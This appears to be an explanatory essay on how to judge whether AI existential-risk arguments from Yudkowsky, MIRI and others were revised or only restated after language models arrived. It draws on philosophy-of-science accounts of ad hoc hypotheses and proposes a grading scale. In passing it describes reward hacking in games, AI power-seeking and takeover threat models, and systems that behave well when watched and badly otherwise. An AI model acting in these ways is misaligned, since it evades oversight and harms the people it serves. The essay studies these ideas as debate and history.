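# Judging whether AI risk arguments were revised or restated when there is no authoritative text

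## The charge that the arguments changed, and why it is hard to test

The AI risk case is the family of arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control. One of its earliest and most prolific proponents is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Since capable language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 arrived, critics have said that Yudkowsky and people who think like him changed their arguments to fit evidence that had gone against them. Those accused have often replied that they held their present view all along. The disagreement is about what particular people argued before a particular date, so the evidence is in old texts. However, nobody ever set out the case in one authoritative statement, and the existing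 texts range from emails written in 2000 to a popular book published in 2025.

### The argument and its vocabulary

In a survey published in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) build the central argument for AI risk from answers to four questions. First, an AI system would seek power because money, computing hardware and staying switched on help with a wide variety of goals, a claim that philosophers call instrumental convergence. Second, it might get power because it might far exceed any human at persuasion or weapons design, its copies might be very numerous, or people might hand over control because it is useful. Third, this would end in catastrophe because the system would compete with humans for resources and might disable anyone able to interfere. Fourth, someone would release such a system because companies and governments compete, some people doubt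 the danger, and a system might behave well during development and badly afterwards. All four answers rely on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine benevolent.

Even this argument is only one of several for AI risk. The research group AI Impacts lists a version of it first in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

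Debates about whether the case has changed use a few recurring terms. Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals match those of people. Outer alignment means giving the AI the right goal, and inner alignment means getting the trained AI to hold that goal. Bales and colleagues describe a failure of roughly each kind. In a boat-racing game, designers rewarded a system for collecting points when they wanted it to win the race, so it steered in circles collecting points. Another system learned to gather shields in a game with monsters and kept gathering them where there were no monsters. Its designers had rewarded the right thing, but the behaviour it learned made sense only in the conditions it was trained in.

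Value specification, sometimes called value identification, is the problem of writing down or otherwise defining a function that ranks outcomes as humans would. It differs from understanding human values and from caring about them. In a 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a machine that understood human values might still lie about them or stay silent, whereas a solution to value specification would give engineers a ranking they could inspect and use.

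Fast takeoff is a rapid rise in AI ability from below human level to far above it. "FOOM" is the informal name for an extreme version, in which an AI improves its own abilities, which makes it better at AI research, and repeats the process until it surpasses all of humanity combined. *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky's latest book, calls this probably the most controversial premise among people who seriously worry about superintelligence. The speed matters because it would leave little chance to learn from mistakes made with weaker systems.

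### Where people set out the case

The earliest of these texts are emails that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list, a forum for people who expected technology to transform human life, and to SL4, a list he created. By October 2000 he was telling the Extropians that he hoped to talk Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, out of expecting an AI that grew slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was more likely, and wanted Goertzel at least to agree that designers should prepare for one. In 2001 the institute published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to design a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI.

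According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the blog Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers, and Yudkowsky's posts became the basis of the community blog LessWrong in February 2009. Collier finds the basic MIRI story mostly in writing from 2005 to 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued at length about takeoff, and MIRI republished the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). MIRI staff wrote technical papers and gave talks. From about 2015 to 2017, Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares, the researcher Paul Christiano and others wrote for Arbital, a wiki that its makers hoped would succeed Wikipedia. Yudkowsky alone wrote about a quarter of a million words there, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

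The fullest early statement is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* calls it the most fleshed-out version of the argument, though Bostrom directed that institute. Garfinkel himself is a less partial source. He was a researcher there who supported work on AI risk but doubted much of the reasoning behind it. In his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), he said that the published case for catastrophic accidents consisted mostly of Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays and a few shorter pieces.

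Other authors later published books, including Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) places Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) in that line. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Even this book does not contain the whole argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares answer many objections in an online supplement, which includes *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, a page on language models.

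### What language models brought

Many of the older texts illustrate the danger with a machine that takes an instruction literally. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Barnett observed that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, generally did what a user intended rather than what the user had literally said, and that it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, though nobody had yet built a superintelligence.

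Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans in general science, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another person's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Anyone who took that remark at face value would have expected machines to become able to take over the world soon after they could understand English.

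Such doubts are older than GPT-4, however. Garfinkel pointed out in 2018 that engineers could already train systems to do things nobody could specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, and asked why human preferences should be so much harder. His objection was speculative then, but language models have since let anybody with a chatbot try it out.

### The charge and the reply

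The general charge is that proponents originally gave one reason to expect catastrophe, and when evidence appeared against it, they kept the conclusion, gave a different reason for it, and denied that anything had changed. Proponents reply that the supposedly new reason was the argument from the start, that critics had misread it, and that the evidence therefore never bore on it.

Barnett presents both sides in a short dialogue, which he labels a caricature. The critics say that MIRI expected machines to have trouble understanding human values, and the MIRI side answers that the difficulty was always getting machines to care about those values. Barnett does not fully accept either version, and his own argument is about value specification.

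Two years later he put the complaint more broadly. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay published by the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares meet challenging evidence by maintaining that their theories "were always compatible" with it. The essay leaves open whether the two men reinterpret their past claims or whether those claims were vague enough to fit anything, and concludes that nobody can falsify the theory either way. The difference matters a lot for judging whether the arguments changed, because someone who reinterprets an old claim has changed position without admitting it, while someone whose old claim was vague predicted too little but may not have changed position at all.

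Collier's complaint sounds like the opposite one. She writes that AI systems today differ completely from those Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, yet the core of MIRI's story has stayed the same. But she also notices a change in the reasons given for that story. In 2006, on her account, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would build AI by hand, and he expected its values to shift suddenly as it improved itself. The 2025 book argues from the fact that engineers "grow" modern AI through training and cannot insert values directly. Both conclude that the AI will end up with alien values. So a critic can complain that the reasons have changed too much and also that the conclusions have changed too little.

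Garfinkel called this pattern "justification drift". He said that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its stated reasons change, the community should treat that as a warning, since it may be a sign of motivated reasoning. He did not accuse anyone of having drifted.

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) found that *Superintelligence* combined a focus on alignment with the assumption of a sudden jump in capability, and concluded that catastrophe was likely. Newer arguments left out parts of this case. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace kept the alignment problem but dropped the assumption of a sudden jump, while others turned to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. These changes came before GPT-4 existed, so they cannot have been a response to it.

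People sometimes admit that they have changed their minds. In November 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective, and that he had since got over this. Collier notes that Yudkowsky founded his institute to build a superintelligence and only later turned it towards the risks. Revisions like these are easy to establish, but it is harder to judge cases where the author says there was no revision.

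### A theory with a founding text

Charles Darwin's theory of evolution is an easier case. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 and revised it in five more British editions, the last in 1872. The textual scholar Barbara Bordalejo compared all six by computer and reported around 2,250 sentence-level changes and more than 15,000 changes to words or phrases (*Introduction to the Online Variorum of Darwin's Origin of Species*, 2009). Darwin also made small changes in tone, such as removing the phrase "I think" 29 times.

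From the third edition on, Darwin also printed a list of alterations at the front, and his letters often show who prompted them. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Rewriting Origin* follows one such change. Darwin argued in 1859 that temperate plants had crossed the tropics along cool mountain ranges during glacial periods. The botanist Joseph Hooker doubted that tropical plants could have survived such cold. Darwin admitted the difficulty in the fourth edition, and in the fifth he answered it with James Croll's theory that ice ages alternate between the hemispheres. A reader can therefore see that he revised the argument, in which edition, and in response to whose criticism.

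Darwin left at least one change off his lists, and some alterations appeared only in foreign editions. Bordalejo's totals also differ from those of an earlier editor, Morse Peckham, because he counted altered sentences and she counted every alteration within them. But these disputes are about how to describe a known set of texts by one man, and anyone can check them against those texts.

### Four obstacles

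The AI risk case has many authors, and as Barnett and colleagues remark, no single text unifies them. Barnett's earlier post treats Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger together, though a footnote concedes that each has his own nuanced views. Grouping them may be fair, since all three worked at one institute, but grouping a whole community is riskier. If Bostrom, in 2014, assumed a sudden jump and Christiano later argued without one, the community's argument changed even if neither man changed his mind. One reader of Adamczewski's summary made a similar point, saying that people who feared misuse of AI surely existed in 2010 and that perhaps the community had widened to include them.

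The texts are also scattered, and many can change after publication. Barnett's post now opens with an added note warning against a misreading. Collier altered her review after Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version. Arbital closed as a project in 2017. In 2025 the LessWrong team moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong, where users can edit them, though the site keeps an edit history. The team also arranged some of the pages in a reading order, in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. The originals had no set order, and neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection.

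Sources get even simple dates wrong. LessWrong's history says SL4 was created around 2001, while Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. The earlier date must be closer, because Yudkowsky mentioned discussions on SL4 in his message of October 2000. Collier says the Singularity Institute took the name MIRI in 2014, but it was already publishing under that name in 2013. A year's error, though harmless in a book review, could reverse a verdict about who said what before a given event. Garfinkel believed that many arguments were being shared only in private or had never been shared at all, which would leave some of the relevant reasoning with no date.

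With this much text, a critic and a defender can both find a sentence that suits them, sometimes in the same document. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda states that it is not enough for a system to work out the intended goals, because its builders must also make it pursue them, which helps the defenders. Shortly afterwards it states that writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form is implausible even for simple tasks, which helps the critics. A reader shown only one of these sentences would get a wrong idea of what MIRI was worried about. Barnett reproduces both in a long extract.

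Finally, most of the authors are alive and say what they meant. Yudkowsky replied to Collier that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and she disagrees. He knows things about his past intentions that no reader can, but he also has a reputation at stake. A later explanation can be sincere and still go beyond the original. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, a participant in the early discussions remembers that Yudkowsky had wanted to build Friendly AI since about the start of SL4, and that what this meant "got clearer over time". If the idea was still taking shape in 2000, an honest account written today may contain more than anyone had worked out then.

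## What counts as anticipated, improvised or ad hoc

The definitions have to be set before anyone opens the old texts, because a reader who sets them afterwards will be tempted to fit them to what they found. A later argument is anticipated if someone stated it, or stated premises from which it follows, in a text written before an agreed cut-off date. It is improvised if people first put it forward in response to contrary evidence. A change is ad hoc if it saves a theory from contrary evidence but brings no independent support and no new testable consequence.

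Whether a change counts as "anticipated" or "improvised" depends on dates, while whether it counts as "ad hoc" depends on what it contributes. Philosophers of science have disagreed about how to define "ad hoc" since the 1930s. Their definitions require different evidence from the written record, which matters a lot when that record consists of blog posts and forum comments.

### What makes a change ad hoc

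Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, gave the simplest test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports his definition, under which a conjecture counts as ad hoc when someone proposes it to deal with one specific problem and nobody can test it in any other way. He thought such conjectures make a theory less testable, because the theory becomes compatible with something it used to rule out. To apply this test, a reader needs versions of the argument from before and after the change, both precise enough to show what would count against them. Informal essays and talks often aren't that precise.

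The link with testability is also weaker than Popper believed. In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, the philosopher Samuel Schindler repeats a counterexample. Someone who believes that all bread nourishes, and then hears of harmful bread from one region of France, might then claim that all bread nourishes except bread from that region. The new claim is obviously a patch, but it is about as easy to test as the original.

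Adolf Grünbaum found a more damaging problem in Popper's favourite example. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, but Michelson and Morley's experiment found no sign of the Earth moving through it. Lorentz and FitzGerald suggested that objects contract as they move through the aether, by just enough to hide the effect. Popper cited this as a rescue that nobody could test independently. In 1959 Grünbaum pointed out that the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment had tested a further consequence of the hypothesis and shown it to be false, and Popper conceded the point. Grünbaum concluded that an ad hoc hypothesis may well have independent consequences, but that when people judge it ad hoc, either nobody has evidence for those consequences or the evidence has gone against them. On this view, new evidence can make an ad hoc hypothesis respectable,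 so a judgment that a hypothesis is ad hoc should be dated.

Grünbaum also doubted that Popper could define what it means for a new theory to have more content than the old one. John Worrall (2003) illustrates the difficulty in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*. Let T be Newton's theory, A the assumption that there are seven planets, and A′ the assumption that there is an eighth. On the obvious definition, T with A′ has more content if it has all the consequences of T with A and some others. But T with A implies that there is no eighth planet, and T with A′ implies that there is one, so neither set of consequences contains the other, however much better the new theory is. Worrall proposes counting only correct observable consequences and excluding the data used to make the change. The same logical point applies to any argument whose author replaces a premise with one that contradicts it, so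 a defender cannot describe the new argument as the old one with more detail.

Imre Lakatos, in *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1978), judged whole series of theories. Each theory in a series adds clauses to the one before, or reinterprets its terms, to deal with some awkward result. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Lakatos especially criticized theorists who remove a contradiction only by redefining their words. He also distinguished three ways of being ad hoc. A change may make no new predictions, make new predictions that nobody has confirmed, or make confirmed predictions that come from patching rather than from the programme's own plan for development.

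To apply Lakatos's test, a reader therefore needs the successive versions in dated order, the predictions people attached to each at the time, and some early statement of the plan. Lakatos wanted the scores of rival programmes "recorded and publicly displayed at all times". Nobody kept an agreed record of this kind for the AI risk case, so the reader has to reconstruct one. Lakatos also warned that a programme badly behind its rivals may recover, and that nobody should demand progress at every step. A few years without successful predictions would therefore not be enough to condemn a line of argument.

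Elie Zahar and Worrall asked what the theorist had used to build the theory. Zahar proposed that a fact counts as novel if it was not part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve. Worrall's *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006) argues that whether the evidence came before or after the theory makes no difference by itself. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein published general relativity, but it still strongly supports the theory because Einstein did not use it to build the theory. Worrall contrasts this with a creationist who, when shown fossils, answers that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-like patterns already in the rocks. This version of creationism fits the fossils perfectly, but only because the creationist used them to construct it.

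Worrall's test requires the most evidence, because a reader needs drafts, letters or notes that show what an author was working from, and few bloggers publish those. Alan Musgrave also objected to the test in principle, pointing out that if two scientists reached the same theory by different routes, the same evidence might support one scientist's theory and not the other's. Schindler remarks in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* that outsiders can rarely see how a scientist constructed a theory, but he finds a second version of the test in Worrall's work. This version depends only on whether the theory contains a free parameter, meaning a blank that the evidence could fill in, and a reader can usually tell that from the text alone.

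Worrall's example of a blank is the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist who already accepts that light is a wave can calculate the wavelength from the spacing of interference fringes. The measurement is excellent evidence for that figure, but on Worrall's account it does not support the wave theory. Some AI risk arguments have similar blanks. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that the institute had mostly made no predictions about the path that machine learning would take to superintelligence. If that is accurate, the arrival of fluent language models filled in the path but is not evidence for or against MIRI's conclusion about where it ends, and MIRI cannot claim to have predicted the path.

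Other accounts focus on whether the theory gave any reason to expect the new hypothesis. Jarrett Leplin argued in 1975 that people who call a hypothesis ad hoc are really expressing doubt about the theory it is meant to rescue. On his account, they think the hypothesis hides deep problems in a theory that needs serious revision. Schindler counts about a dozen conditions in Leplin's account. One is that the theory has other problems that there is good reason to connect with the awkward result, so a reader would need to know which other problems people recognised at the time. Schindler objects that a theory might have only one known problem. Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, rejects Leplin's assumption that scientists share a single concept of the ad hoc.

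Schindler's own account is based on coherence. He calls a hypothesis introduced to save a theory from a piece of evidence ad hoc if the evidence supports it but neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives any good reason to believe it. For example, Ptolemy's astronomy placed the Earth at the centre. To explain why Mercury and Venus never stray far from the Sun, its supporters simply stipulated that the centres of those planets' small circles stay on the line between Earth and Sun. In Copernicus's system, the two planets orbit inside the Earth's orbit, so they have to appear near the Sun. Schindler allows for degrees of ad hocness, since a theory may give stronger or weaker reasons for a hypothesis. To apply his test, a reader needs the premises that authors stated earlier and a fair idea of what informed people believed at the time, and can often find both.

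*Moving Too Fast* uses a stricter standard, counting a hypothesis accepted under pressure from contrary evidence as ad hoc unless the theory's core, its auxiliary assumptions and the evidence together entail it. In *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, Smid (2022) counts a solution as ad hoc if it fails to meet the theory's own requirements for explanation. He applies this definition to philosophy as well as science, which is useful here because much of the AI risk case is philosophical argument.

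Schindler surveyed 492 natural and social scientists and 86 philosophers about what makes a hypothesis ad hoc, but the scientists' answers do not settle the matter. Around 60 per cent of the scientists and 67.5 per cent of the philosophers agreed that ad hoc hypotheses lack independent empirical support. Only about 40 per cent of each group agreed that such hypotheses fit badly with existing knowledge, the option closest to Schindler's own account. However, he has a fair argument against the majority. Physicists had complained that the theory behind the Higgs boson contained many values they had to put in by hand. The discovery of the particle gave the theory independent support, but those values remained just as arbitrary.

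For AI risk arguments, it seems best to ask both whether the changed argument has gained support from anything other than the evidence that prompted the change, and whether the earlier premises gave any reason to expect the change. A reader can answer both questions from public texts and should report both answers if they differ.

### Early arguments and supported arguments

The prediction of Neptune is an example of a change that was improvised but not ad hoc. Uranus was departing from its calculated orbit. In 1845 and 1846 John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, working independently, assumed that Newton was right and used the discrepancy to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to cause it. They proposed the planet because of the contrary evidence, and astronomers then found it in 1846.

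Worrall credits the Neptune hypothesis because its prediction succeeded. Schindler thinks it was not ad hoc even before anyone saw the planet, because Newton's theory gave good reason to suspect that another body was pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier used the same reasoning on Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet called Vulcan, close to the Sun. Observers searched for it during eclipses and found nothing. The two proposals were equally improvised and testable, and differed only in whether the planet existed.

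A change can be both improvised and ad hoc. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that a comet thrown out by Jupiter had caused catastrophes described in the Bible. He then found that some cultures with good records had mentioned no such events, and suggested that they had collective amnesia. Worrall considers this close to a pure case of an ad hoc change, because it applied to exactly the cultures whose records were a problem and led to no further prediction that historical records could test.

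An argument can also be old and still be no help as evidence. In certain quantum experiments, physicists separate two particles and choose how to measure each one. The results are more closely correlated than two assumptions together allow. The first is that neither measurement affects the other, and the second is that the choice of measurement is unconnected to any hidden properties of the particles. The usual response is to give up the first. Superdeterminists give up the second, and suppose that conditions going back to the Big Bang determined both the particles' properties and the experimenters' choices. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, cites a version of this idea from 1988.

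Thirty years later, another group used light from quasars billions of light years away to select the measurements, so that any hidden connection would have to be extremely old. Superdeterminists did not have to improvise an answer, since they had always allowed the connection to go back to the beginning of the universe. But the same answer would have been available however the experimenters had selected the measurements. Kitajima notes that physicists who have built superdeterministic models acknowledge that these yield no new predictions. He thinks a version that gave a definite figure for the strength of the connection might do better.

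The AI risk case includes a similar clause, that a dangerous system might behave well during development and badly afterwards. If an early text contains this clause, then nobody invented it to explain away well-behaved chatbots. Their good behaviour still wouldn't be evidence of danger, because a safe system would behave well too. The clause gains support only if a system does something we would expect from a dangerous system of this kind but not from a safe one, such as behaving worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

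### Open and silent revisions

Christiano openly revised a view in a 2023 reply to Barnett on LessWrong. He wrote that he had been wrong to expect long-horizon reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on the results of long sequences of actions, to matter more than it had. He said this had moved him towards thinking alignment was easier, though he still worried about the technique. In the same discussion, Bensinger said that events had falsified an early MIRI prediction that adding computing power without deep new insights into intelligence was less likely to be the key to progress.

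Admitting a revision does not make it a good one. *On Not Counting the Cost* (2014) explains that when a theory can fit some evidence only with an unlikely extra assumption, and its rivals need no such assumption, the evidence lowers the theory's probability. Suppose, to take invented figures, that someone is 50 per cent confident in a theory. The theory fits new evidence only if a further assumption holds, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being true if the theory is. If the theory is false, the evidence had a 50 per cent chance of appearing. By Bayes's rule, confidence in the theory should fall to about 17 per cent. Someone who adds the assumption but remains 50 per cent confident has not accounted for how unlikely it was.

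Christiano said which way the error had moved his estimate, so he appears to have counted it. When a revision is silent, readers can't check how it affected the author's confidence because they don't know that anything changed. Most scientists in Schindler's survey would accept ad hoc hypotheses under certain circumstances, and 16 of the 234 who described those circumstances said that one must be explicit about what one is doing. A verdict should record openness separately, because whether a revision was open doesn't settle whether it was ad hoc or an improvement.

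### A scale of verdicts

A yes-or-no judgment of whether someone anticipated a view would hide most of the difficult cases, so the scale below has five grades. For each grade, the last column gives an invented sentence that an author might have written before the cut-off date. The later claim is the same in every case: "machines of about human ability will reliably do what their users intend".

| Verdict | Criterion | Invented early sentence |
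|---|---|---|
| Stated in advance | The text asserts the later claim, in the same words or in words with the same meaning | "Household robots will do what we mean long before anyone builds a superintelligence." |
| Implied by stated premises | A reader can derive the claim from what the text asserts, adding only what was common knowledge at the time | "Companies will sell millions of machines as able as we are, and customers will buy only machines that reliably do what they intend." |
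| Merely compatible | The text fits the claim and fits its denial equally well | "Methods that work on household robots will fail on a superintelligence." |
| Contradicted | The text and the claim cannot both be true | "Even a machine as clever as its owner will keep misreading what the owner wants." |
| Too vague to decide | Careful readers cannot agree on what the text rules out | "Getting machines to do what we want is harder than it looks." |

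Only the top two grades count as anticipation. "Implied" is the easiest grade to abuse, because a reader who adds enough assumptions can derive almost any conclusion from almost any text. Anyone who claims that a conclusion was implied should write out the steps and list every added assumption. Even then, credit should go to the argument rather than the author, who may never have noticed the implication.

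The 2023 discussion on LessWrong centred on the difference between "stated" and "merely compatible". One participant quoted an earlier comment in which the researcher Abram Demski said that one safety method might help with house-cleaning robots but was not obviously helpful for superintelligence. The participant took this as evidence that people had never thought the robots were the real problem. Barnett replied that Demski was asking for methods that would still work on superintelligence, which is different from predicting that the robots would be easy. He remembered many people saying that existing methods would not scale up, and far fewer saying that they would work well up to human level. If Barnett read the comment correctly, it belongs in the third grade.

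An early text graded "contradicted" establishes a revision if the same author later makes the claim, but one graded "too vague" does not. The distinction matters because Barnett and colleagues left open whether old claims had been reinterpreted or were always vague. If an author's early texts receive different grades, the verdict should list each grade with the date of its text rather than average them.

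None of the grades proves that an argument was improvised, because an earlier text may exist that nobody has found. To call an argument improvised, a critic needs some sign that it was a response to the contrary evidence, such as its author first using it to answer a question about GPT-4. Without such a sign, the critic can fairly say only that the argument was "first found after the cut-off date". Whether the change was ad hoc is a separate question.

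### The cut-off date

The cut-off should depend on when the contrary evidence became public, not when critics first complained, because an author could have noticed the evidence and adjusted well before then. For disputes about language models, a reasonable cut-off is the end of 2019. OpenAI made GPT-3 public partway through 2020, and anyone who wrote about AI after that could have seen a machine produce fluent text on almost any subject. Placing the cut-off at the end of a year makes it easier to apply to texts whose exact date is uncertain.

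Texts from 2020 to 2022 are ambiguous evidence that a view was stated in advance. GPT-3 was fluent but often continued the text of a request instead of fulfilling it. OpenAI did not release versions trained to follow instructions until 2022, and GPT-4 followed in 2023. An essay from 2021 can therefore show that its author held a view before GPT-4, which is enough to answer an accusation about GPT-4 in particular, but not that the author reached the view without any evidence from large language models. Such texts belong in the record, marked as ambiguous, but they should not change a verdict to "stated in advance".

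The year 2019 is also an imperfect cut-off, since OpenAI announced the smaller GPT-2 that February. A cautious reader can repeat the exercise with a cut-off at the end of 2018 to see whether any verdict changes. People inside AI companies may also have seen relevant results before the public did.

The cut-off applies to documents, so a belief that left no written record does not qualify. Christiano wrote in 2023 that by 2017 he had expected training on human feedback to work pretty well with language models. He said his research choices and discussions at OpenAI reflected this, but his public writing did not clearly do so. His account may be entirely true, but the expectation would count as "stated in advance" only if someone produced a document from the time that recorded it.

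### Recording in advance what would count

These judgements would be easier if people had written down beforehand which events would change their minds. Barnett tried something close to this in his 2023 LessWrong comment, which set off the discussion with Christiano and Bensinger. He started from a 2019 blog post in which the AI researchers Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov described a household robot that breaks things while cleaning. Its designers rewarded it for a clean house but forgot to mention everything that should stay as it was. Shah and Krasheninnikov made clear that they were not discussing the separate problem of systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

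Barnett then asked readers to suppose that someone builds a reliable room-cleaning robot between 2024 and 2029. It cleans the room as its user intends, finishes in a reasonable time, breaks no vases, respects basic moral norms, and lets people shut it down whenever they like. He thought such a robot would solve a substantial part of the problem as the 2019 post had described it, and that people should say so and revise their views. He expected many LessWrong readers to respond instead that this had never been the hard part.

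In the comment, Barnett settles in advance several things that people usually argue about afterwards. He describes the event in enough detail for others to recognise it, gives a period of years, names the earlier text and says how he would interpret the result. The obvious weakness is that he also wrote his opponents' answer for them, and their own commitments would be more useful. Someone who believes that we would learn nothing about superintelligence from obedient household robots could say so now, and add what a machine would have to do, and by when, to make them less worried.

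A commitment of this kind is more useful when it includes probabilities. In autumn 2018 Christiano wrote down and shared a set of forecasts, including a 7.5 per cent chance that by 2028 people would build AI that could transform the world by training it on short tasks, with human feedback or other easily obtained measures of success. When he looked at the forecasts again in 2023, he could see that he had taken this route seriously but had not expected it. Because he had written the figure down, he could not later remember it as 1 per cent or 50, even though no single outcome can prove a 7.5 per cent forecast right or wrong.

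## Deciding whose words count

Christiano's forecast is easy to attribute because he alone wrote it. Most people who say that the arguments changed are accusing a larger group, such as MIRI or "the AI safety community". The unit of attribution is the person, organisation, community or line of argument to which a reader ascribes an earlier claim. The choice of unit matters a lot, because a claim may be old for one unit and new for another.

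In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one participant disputed that MIRI or Yudkowsky deserved credit for predicting how modern AI systems misbehave. Researchers in reinforcement learning had noticed such behaviour before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, two of them rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

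Reinforcement learning researchers had therefore long known that a system may exploit a badly designed reward by the time Yudkowsky founded his institute. He may still have anticipated today's failures, since he could have done so without being the first. The bicycle story also falls well short of the conclusion that the same fault in a much more capable machine would be catastrophic.

### Four possible units

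A single named author is usually the safest choice. One person wrote the texts, could have remembered them, and can reasonably be asked whether they are consistent. However, the verdict applies only to that author.

Even one person's views can change over time. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner complained that commentators describe John Locke's politics using views that Locke held in his fifties and would have rejected in his thirties. Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded his institute and in his mid-forties when the 2025 book came out, so any claim about what he believed needs a date.

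The joint book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commits both Yudkowsky and Soares to its contents from 2025 onwards, but it does not make Soares responsible for what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001. The same applies to joint texts by their critics. When commenters suggested that running an AI company had shaped the Mechanize essay, Barnett answered that he had expressed scepticism in hundreds of comments, posts and messages from at least 2023, before he had any intention of starting a company. If those texts match his recollection, they show that his view predates his plans for a company, but not when his co-authors, Erdil and Besiroglu, reached theirs.

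Official documents make it easier to say what an organisation held at a given time, but staff come and go, and a document may conceal disagreements among the people who signed it. An organisation can also change its plans without changing the premises behind them, so two accounts that seem to conflict may both be right. In the forum discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that he had sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he realised that alignment might be a problem and told the main funder, who had been funding the institute to build AI as fast as possible. In the early 2020s he announced that he did not expect technical work on alignment to be finished in time, and MIRI mostly turned to warning the world. Another participant wrote that the core views of Yudkowsky and MIRI dated from roughly 2005 and had not changed since, despite the success of deep learning.

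Many people want to know about a community as a whole, but it is the hardest unit to handle. It has no membership list, nobody can speak for it, and claims about what it used to think often come from memory. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction*, another post on the forum, discusses people who give great weight to the very distant future. It reports its author's "sense" that over the last few years they have moved from preventing extinction towards addressing other dangers, such as a few people using AI to seize extreme power. This may well be right, and the post carefully lists social explanations for the shift alongside good reasons for it. But the post also says that ten years ago it "seemed plausible" that AI would not understand human goals at all, and a reader cannot check this without knowing to whom it seemed plausible.

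The philosopher William MacAskill replied with results from his survey of participants at a meeting on existential security that February. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power above the risk from misaligned AI. He warned that only 16 people had answered and that they had probably selected themselves. Even a much larger survey would show only what people thought that month, unless someone had asked them the same question earlier.

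The remaining option is to follow a line of argument, meaning a set of premises and a conclusion, through whichever writers used it. This suits questions such as whether the case for AI risk still needs a particular premise. However, a change in the argument does not show that any writer changed their mind, or hid having done so, because the different versions may come from different writers.

It is also hard to say where one argument ends and another begins. In January 2019, struck by how varied people's reasons for worrying were at a conference he had attended, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). He counted at least six serious arguments, each of which a person could accept while rejecting the others. In a later note, Ngo said his views had shifted significantly and that he now saw most of the six as facets of one core argument.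 A writer who moved from one of the six to another would have switched arguments by Ngo's original count, but might only have changed emphasis by his later view.

### Two authors standing for a field

Barnett and colleagues wanted to answer the people who say that their company's work will destroy the world, but complained at the start of their essay that there is "no standard argument to respond to". They settled on Yudkowsky as the community's central figure, and on his book with Soares as the closest thing to a canonical case.

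This is a sensible decision for someone who wants to refute an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares took care over the book, and a critic who ignored it would seem evasive. One defender of the essay said scholars may compare many versions of an argument in Aristotle, but reviewers of living and lesser-known writers do not normally have to. That seems fair when the aim is refutation, but the essay also makes a historical charge, which a reader cannot test using only the latest version of the argument.

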